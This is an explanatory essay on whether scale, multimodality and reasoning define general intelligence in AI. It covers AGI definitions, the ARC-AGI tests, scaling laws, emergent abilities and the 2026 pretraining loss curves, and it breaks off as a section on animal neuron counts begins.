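# Scale, multimodality and reasoning as the marks of general intelligence in AI

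## The claim and what it would take to prove it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) distinguish narrow systems from general ones. A narrow system performs well on one task, or one family of tasks, but cannot do unrelated ones. For example, a neural network that recognises faces cannot translate a letter or plan a journey. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. No machine is an undisputed example. Chatbots such as ChatGPT come closest, because they can translate, write computer code, explain a contract and work through a physics problem without anyone rebuilding them for each task. People disagree about whether this makes them general or only broad.

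*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. In the early 2020s, as language models began to look broadly capable, writers started to list what a general system has that a narrow one lacks. Scale, multimodality and reasoning recur on those lists.

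Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of words or, in models that handle pictures, small patches of an image. Training begins with its largest stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Scale means the number of parameters, the number of tokens in the training data and the amount of computation used in training. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound, touch or motor commands, and a multimodal model takes in or produces more than one. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that build on one another. In a language model, these results usually appear in a chain of thought, the text the model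 writes before its final answer.

### The survey behind the list

*When Brain-inspired AI Meets AGI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a peer-reviewed survey in *Meta-Radiology*, clearly lists characteristics that human intelligence and AGI share. The abstract gives scaling, multimodality and reasoning as examples, and the body also discusses alignment.

They argue for scale by analogy with animals. A fruit fly has around 100,000 neurons, a macaque 1.3 billion and a human 86 billion, and cognitive ability tends to rise with the number of neurons. Similarly, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, beat GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, on a range of language tasks (though GPT-3 also had about fourteen times as much training text). They conclude only that scale "may be a crucial factor", and add that a model's intelligence also depends on its training data, training process and architecture.

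They are firmer about multimodality. They argue that a general system has to solve tasks in any modality, so it is "crucial" that it can learn from several, and that a dog is the same concept whether shown in a picture or named by a word. As evidence that extra modalities help even with text, they cite GPT-4 outperforming ChatGPT on text tasks. The comparison is weak because, by their own account, the two models differed in size as well as modality. They credit GPT-4 with ten trillion parameters, a number OpenAI never published.

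The argument for reasoning is the shortest: people need it to make decisions, solve problems and think critically, so an artificial counterpart needs it too. Zhao and colleagues also report that language models begin to reason once they reach a certain size. If that is right, reasoning is partly a product of scale, and the items on the list are not independent.

Alignment, the fourth characteristic, means that a model does what its users intend and respects human values. Zhao and colleagues hold that a model which makes up facts or ignores instructions falls short of AGI. Alignment should be treated separately because it concerns what a system tends to do, while the other three characteristics concern what it is able to do. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish propensities from capabilities in this way. A machine that had all human cognitive abilities but used them against its owners'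 wishes would be general and badly aligned.

### Four readings

The statement that AGI "has" scale, multimodality and reasoning can mean at least four different things:

- *Typical*: systems that come close to general intelligence tend to have the ingredient.
- *Helpful*: more of the ingredient makes a system more general, other things being equal.
- *Necessary*: no system can be general without it.
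- *Jointly sufficient*: any system that has all three is general.

The claim that these three features are typical of general intelligence is true, and observation is enough to confirm it, but it tells us little. Human brains are large, take in several senses and reason, but they are also warm and wet, so a feature can be typical of intelligent systems without contributing to their intelligence. Showing that a feature helps requires varying it while holding everything else fixed, and the comparisons of GPT-2 with GPT-3 and of ChatGPT with GPT-4 do not do this.

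In their survey, Zhao and colleagues offer the typical kind of evidence, and most of their conclusions are about what helps. They come close to claiming that multimodality and alignment are necessary, but they never claim that the features they list are together sufficient for general intelligence. They described GPT-4 as huge, multimodal and capable of logical reasoning, yet wrote that it could at most be considered an early and incomplete AGI. Among the remaining obstacles, they listed current systems' need for far more examples than people require.

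### Why no ingredient is enough alone

One case is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency, and each ingredient has one.

Recommendation models, which choose the videos or advertisements each user sees, are a test case for scale. Some have more than a trillion parameters, mostly in tables that hold a row of numbers for every user and every item, and they learn from billions of clicks. Yet they only estimate what a person will click on or watch next. A defender of scale could object that a user's row is used only for that user, so this is the wrong kind of scale.

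The objection does not help with a case described in Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found strategies that reliably defeated it. Chollet argues that enough data can substitute for generality. For example, a table could store a good move for each situation and, for a new situation, look up the nearest match. Given unlimited examples, the table would master any video game without getting better at anything else.

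A driving system shows the same about multimodality. It combines camera images, radar echoes and lidar (distance measurements by laser) into one picture of the cars, cyclists and kerbs around it, and uses that picture to steer and brake. This is a demanding form of multimodality because the system has to reconcile different sensors' readings of where each object is, yet it still cannot summarise a page of text.

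The example for reasoning is Deep Blue, the IBM chess engine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched many moves ahead and evaluated each position based on its evaluations of the positions that could follow. Chollet recalls that the computer scientist Allen Newell had expected chess to require planning, means-ends analysis and several kinds of learning. Human players do need these abilities, but Deep Blue's builders built a winning program without them. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

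If we say that searching a tree of moves is not reasoning because real reasoning works on any subject, we make generality part of the definition of reasoning. "Reasoning makes a system general" is then true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how to build a general system.

None of these systems combines all three ingredients, so none of them refutes the joint reading. Refuting it would take a system that is large, multimodal and able to reason, but not general. The leading models of 2026 have all three ingredients, but whether they are general depends on what "general" means.

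### What would refute necessity

A single general system that lacked scale, multimodality or reasoning would disprove the claim that the missing ingredient is necessary. Many general systems that have the ingredient would support the claim only weakly, since their developers may all have copied the same design. Humans have all the ingredients together, so they cannot show which ones were needed.

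Recognising a counterexample is hard because it requires a threshold for what counts as lacking scale, multimodality or reasoning. Every network has some size, so anyone who claims that scale is necessary has to name a size below which generality is impossible, or at least say what the size is relative to. For multimodality, they have to say whether text and images are enough or whether touch and movement are also required. For reasoning, they have to say whether the intermediate steps must be written out or can happen inside the network.

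Scale could also be necessary in practice without being necessary in principle. A small general system may be possible, but engineers using present methods might be unable to build one without first building a large one and learning from it. A theoretical argument can refute the claim that scale is necessary in principle, but refuting the practical claim requires a working small system and an account of how its developers arrived at it.

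### Definitions of AGI

The remaining uncertainty is over "general", and published definitions differ enough to change the verdict.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with rewards that never add up to more than 1, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue does very badly on this measure because it earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and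 little anywhere else. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations does better, because it learns simple regularities in many environments.

Nobody can compute the sum, since no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's inner workings, so their definition does not by itself make any ingredient necessary for intelligence. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that capacities humans lack might produce it too. But they say that a person without one of the familiar capacities would cope with fewer environments, which makes reasoning helpful.

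Chollet rejects a single absolute scale. Human intelligence is itself specialised, he argues: people are good at finding a short route through a set of points and very poor at finding the longest one. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree, relative to some range of tasks, and for AI the sensible range is the human one. Within that range he measures how efficiently a system acquires skill. Schematically, each task contributes

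$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

where priors are what the system knows at the outset, experience is what it takes in while learning, and generalisation difficulty reflects how far the task departs from what system and developer could prepare for. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is the more intelligent. Training data sits in the denominator, so one component of scale counts against a system here, unless the extra data buys enough additional skill on unfamiliar tasks to pay for itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, contains the obvious doubt: efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but the everyday notion is more sprawling than that. Chollet concedes as much, and offers his definition as a useful one among several.

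Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to separate performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. An "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes a version of the table that lists Deep Blue as a virtuoso narrow system and ChatGPT and Llama 2 as emerging AGI.

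Llama 2 handled only text, so this scheme does not require multimodality at its lowest level. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge systems by their capabilities rather than their processes, and hold that physical ability adds to generality but is not required for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme still classes systems only as narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

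OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Plenty of valuable work is physical, such as lifting, cooking, nursing and repairing. If that work counts, a system needs perception and movement, so multimodality is close to necessary, though it would not be if software alone could cover "most" of the total. The charter also requires autonomy, which is not one of the three marks of scale, multimodality and reasoning. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which is much harder to check.

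Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, go furthest towards something one could mark with a pencil. AGI for them matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up from a century of test results, and divide the mind into ten abilities worth 10 per cent each:

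- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. They leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and actuators.

A system that handles only text loses the 20 points for vision and hearing, and some of those for working memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues test partly with images and sound. It therefore cannot be AGI on their definition. A system that cannot reason on the spot is ruled out in the same way. The scoring does not settle whether a mind without sight or hearing could be general in some other sense. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether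 it is enough for a system to perform when asked. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, which suggests that it is not enough.

In Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels scheme, Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, including perception and reasoning. They compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and judge what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so.

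Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University are among the most permissive in what they count as AGI. They declared in a 2023 essay that it had arrived, three years before OpenAI suggested that it might have. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), reports that they based this on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas treats a system's level of ability as independent of its generality, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. Predicting the next word takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so he thinks a system that masters language also becomes able to do an open-ended range of tasks.

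If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, general intelligence requires neither multimodality nor training to write long chains of thought, because the early language models had neither. Scale would still count as a mark of general intelligence, since those models were large. Critics point out that language is a separate faculty in humans, and that people who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to train on the internet first, which is close to Chollet's point about efficiency.

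Much of this disagreement is about what level of general intelligence the models had reached. Someone who follows Morris and colleagues can accept that the models of 2023 were general, but only at the lowest level. Chollet's disagreement is more fundamental. In 2019 he likened deep learning models to the look-up table above, and he thinks that doing many tasks after training on nearly everything does not yet show breadth.

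None of the modern definitions includes the size of a system, and only Gubrud's phrase about the brain's complexity comes close. Two of the schemes include perception and reasoning by name. Whether scale is necessary is therefore an empirical question, while whether multimodality and reasoning are necessary depends partly on which definition one picks.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also built a test to go with his definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five, and a single unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, building the output from scratch, including its height and width. Every cell has to be right. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The only knowledge a solver needs is what psychologists think infants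 start with: that objects persist and hold together, that some things pursue goals, and a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. Every task is unique and some are kept secret, so that neither a system nor its developers can practise for them. Language models can read the grids as rows of integers, so a model without vision can take the test.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format but changed the puzzles, because brute-force search through possible programs had solved too many of the originals. In the new tasks, several rules interact, the solver has to apply a rule repeatedly with each step depending on the last, or a mark in the grid changes how a rule works. Of the three versions, this is the most direct test of multi-step reasoning. The designers tested candidate tasks on 407 people and included in the evaluation sets only those that at least two people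 could solve. A typical task takes a person minutes, while the older ones often took seconds.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grid puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation, in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and argues that static grids miss a large part of that ability. A player sees a board of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels build on what earlier ones taught, and the secret games are deliberately different from the public ones.

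Scoring depends on the number of actions. For each level, the foundation ranks the members of the public who completed it when playing for the first time by how many actions they used, and picks someone near the middle (the third of four or five, for example). It divides that person's action count by the system's and squares the ratio. If the person needed 10 actions and the system 100, the system gets 1 per cent for the level. Later levels count for more, and a cap stops one lucky shortcut from inflating the total. A model can write a chain of thought of any length between moves without penalty, so the score reflects how little experience the system needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

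The official ranking also excludes any purpose-built harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation argues that with a harness designed for these games, scores would reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, and accept the awkward result that the same model then counts as more intelligent in better software.

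## How scale makes models more capable

Since 2020 researchers have measured the effect of scale with better experiments than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3. They train many models of the same design, vary the number of parameters or the amount of data, and record how well each model predicts text it was not trained on. These experiments show how much scale improves prediction. It is harder to determine how much of what current models can do is explained by better prediction, and new data from OpenAI and Anthropic reopened that question in late 2026.

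### Why larger models predict better

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. They feed in "I really like" and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. The average over all the tokens in a body of text is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2, the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

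Training repeats this calculation on batch after batch of text, each time adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Frequent patterns dominate the average loss, so the network learns them first, starting with spelling and common words, then grammar. It learns rarer patterns, such as multiplication, later. To predict reliably what follows "17 × 24 =", a network needs parameters that carry out multiplication, but such problems are a tiny part of internet text.

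More parameters lower the loss because a finite set of numbers can encode only so many patterns, and a larger network has room for rarer ones. More data lowers it because a network cannot learn a pattern that never occurs in its training text, and has trouble telling a pattern that occurs twice from a coincidence. Compute pays for both. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is therefore

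$$C \approx 6ND$$

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) offers one possible explanation for why the loss falls along a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, that a network learns the most useful ones first, and that usefulness declines steadily from each skill to the next. The average loss would then fall smoothly even if the network acquired each skill quite suddenly. They built an artificial task with these properties and got that result. The explanation is still a hypothesis for real language.

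### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure these effects over a wide range for language models of the modern type. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, each doubling of the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, across several orders of magnitude. The network's proportions, such as its ratio of depth to width, mattered little. It recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

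Developers took the advice. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

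with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the penalty for a finite network, and the last is the penalty for finite data. The 2020 experiments had underrated data, Hoffmann and colleagues argued, partly because they used one schedule for shrinking the size of the adjustments during training, whatever the length of the run. Short runs ended before their adjustments had become small enough, so their losses looked worse than they needed to be.

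To test the new formula, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and almost five times the data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND), in operations | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
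| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Given these constants, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have done no better than Chinchilla. Chinchilla, the smaller model, also scored higher on tests of ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it answered 67.5 per cent of questions correctly, against 60 per cent for Gopher.

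The constants were slightly off. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data points from a figure in the paper and could not reproduce the fit. The published error margins were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Their own fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these values Chinchilla still beats Gopher, but by about 0.03 instead of 0.06, and the infinitely large Gopher would now beat Chinchilla. The advice to developers still holds, and it now fits Chinchilla's own design better. At Chinchilla's budget, the new constants imply about 70 billion parameters and a little under 20 tokens for each, which is close to what DeepMind built. The old ones implied several times as many tokens per parameter.

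Either version implies steeply diminishing returns. If a developer splits the compute well, ten times as much of it removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and the next tenfold increase removes about a third of what is left. So if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should fall by less each year.

The 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the cost of training. Smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards, so companies often train them on far more tokens than the ratio calls for. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 for each parameter. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to a modern model's scale.

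### From loss to ability

A model's loss can be easier to predict than its performance on the tasks users care about, such as translating text correctly or writing a program that runs. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the company's engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. They could also forecast how often it would solve a selected set of programming problems, but they wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict.

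*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and collects examples. GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but the 13-billion-parameter version did far better. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Extrapolating from the small models would have suggested that larger models would not improve on these tasks.

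Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a sum has an answer five tokens long and is scored as correct only if every token is right. As a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent, so steady improvement looks like a leap. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer's team also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

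They were right about much of the evidence, and Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. But the leaps still matter, because a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong, and a program that almost compiles can't be run.

Scoring does not explain every case either. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted ability against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the same tests, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more data. On some tests, including MMLU and school mathematics, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2 and then climbed, even under smoother scoring rules. For models that have only been through pretraining, loss predicts ability better than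 size does, and some abilities do have thresholds.

Those thresholds are hard to forecast, especially on multiple-choice tests, where a model's accuracy also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options, and that division fluctuates as compute grows. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that giving a small model extra training on a task makes it improve at a lower level of scale, and that the size of this shift helps locate the threshold. In the best cases, they could predict the threshold using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. When OpenAI published its models' losses in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (quoted by the blogger TheZvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity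 As Measure of Intelligence*).

### The loss curves of 2026

Companies stopped publishing figures like Chinchilla's as competition grew, so for several years outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not trained further. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

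In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from a single process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent here, because the better a program predicts the next token, the fewer bits it needs to record the actual token.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. A Swedish news article, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026),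 reports that other ways of drawing the lines give a speed-up of four to ten times. Any speed-up in that range is hard to reconcile with diminishing returns unless something about pretraining changed.

The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though TheZvi doubts it. TheZvi also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch before 2026 may hide some progress. Ord also worries that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better on a code test than they are. Ivanov, in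 *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some reassurance. He measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, corrected for tokenizers, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly.

A second company's data helps more. On 4 December Anthropic published its own curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report, lists the values. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three successive versions of Claude Sonnet stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Anthropic's strongest internal model 0.225 in November. (The two companies use different test data, so nobody can compare Anthropic's 0.225 with the 0.732 of OpenAI's internal model.)

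By these figures, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and about twice as fast afterwards. Most of the speed-up depends on the unreleased model. Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, close to the old trend. Techkoll reports that METR reads the curve similarly, with Anthropic's loss also seeming to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

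### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster

OpenAI's flat stretch is the best clue to the cause of the bend. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the bend is mostly the end of a delay. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied its saved-up improvements and put idle computing power to use in a few quick steps, the loss would drop steeply for a while even if the underlying speed of research hadn't changed. gw calls this the explanation to beat and criticises METR for omitting it.

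It fits the timing well. It also predicts that the steep decline will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, so models released in 2027 should help to test it.

Larger training runs also lower the loss, so compute may account for part of the drop. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each point. Raschka asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

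At Anthropic, better methods seem to have improved models more than added compute has. McCandlish, co-author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many used far fewer. That ceiling is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, but the models are far more capable than a developer in 2022 would have expected from a 170-fold increase. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of how quickly methods improve, all of which imply that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of roughly three to four each year. Some gains are larger. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the start-up matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, or around half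 of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020.

Efficiency gains complicate the claim that scale makes models capable. Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes with parameters, data and compute when the training method is fixed. Over several years the method also changes, and so do the constants in the laws. A model with a low loss still predicts text well, but it is no longer necessarily very large.

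The most consequential explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is happening at Anthropic, drawing on an investigation by Cotra's colleagues at METR, who had unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said it might soon reach this threshold, and Cotra concludes that it already has.

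This evidence comes from the company with the gentler loss curve, and the dates are also a problem. gw estimates that a large training run takes three to four months, so the models at the bend in OpenAI's curve must have come from methods that researchers developed in 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were much less useful to them. AI assistance could more easily explain why the loss kept falling through the rest of 2026.

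Reasoning models, rather than AI agents, may explain Anthropic's acceleration. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The index combines the results of many tests into one score and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. It coincided with reasoning models, and Anthropic's may have had the same cause and come later. Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that three of four measures of ability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and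 no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on.

On this evidence, delayed gains best explain why OpenAI's drop was so abrupt. It is still uncertain how much AI assistance contributed at either company.

### What the loss leaves out

No sevenfold acceleration was obvious in OpenAI's test results, though one should have been if pretraining loss measured intelligence. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one built by METR shows a change in trend in early 2026. In Epoch's published table, scores rose fairly steadily from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro eleven months later.

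OpenAI's earlier models show the opposite mismatch. The losses below were measured on OpenAI's code, and the scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of the index. 机器之心 reports both.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI scaled up pretraining to improve GPT-4.5, which gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Sonnet models also improved without a change in loss, though by less. The three with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

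Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains why loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan, who was first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it on the base model, before they use reinforcement learning to train the model to solve science problems, write working code and act as a helpful assistant, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in that stage. Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Even if so, two models with equal losses can differ greatly in what they can do.

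Developers can also worsen the loss without harming the finished model, for example by changing how quickly the adjustments shrink near the end of pretraining. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be highly capable.

Three other METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a way to reconcile the two kinds of measurement in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Loss measures how well a model predicts a single token. For the capability indices, a model can write as many tokens as it needs before answering, and models differ in how much they gain from the extra length. Better prediction and better use of extra tokens both raise the index. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models would have improved mostly by making better use of long answers, so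 the loss stayed flat while the index rose. In 2026, more of the improvement would have come from prediction, so the loss fell sharply while the index kept rising at the same pace. This is a hypothesis, and METR treats such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports. It does account for both the loss curve and the steady rise of the index, which none of the explanations of the loss curve does alone.

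Ivanov's data on 19 models give a rough estimate of how much progress came from better next-token prediction and how much from other things. All 19 are reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date, which together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (35 to 75 per cent, given the uncertainty) came from something other than better next-token prediction. Ivanov does not know whether the same is true of the leading closed models.

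## Whether general intelligence needs great size

Larger language models are more capable, but this doesn't show that a general system has to be large. Zhao and colleagues began their case for scale with animals, so this section examines that comparison first. Since 2025, researchers have also built very small networks that solve puzzles on which much larger models failed.

### Neuron counts in animals

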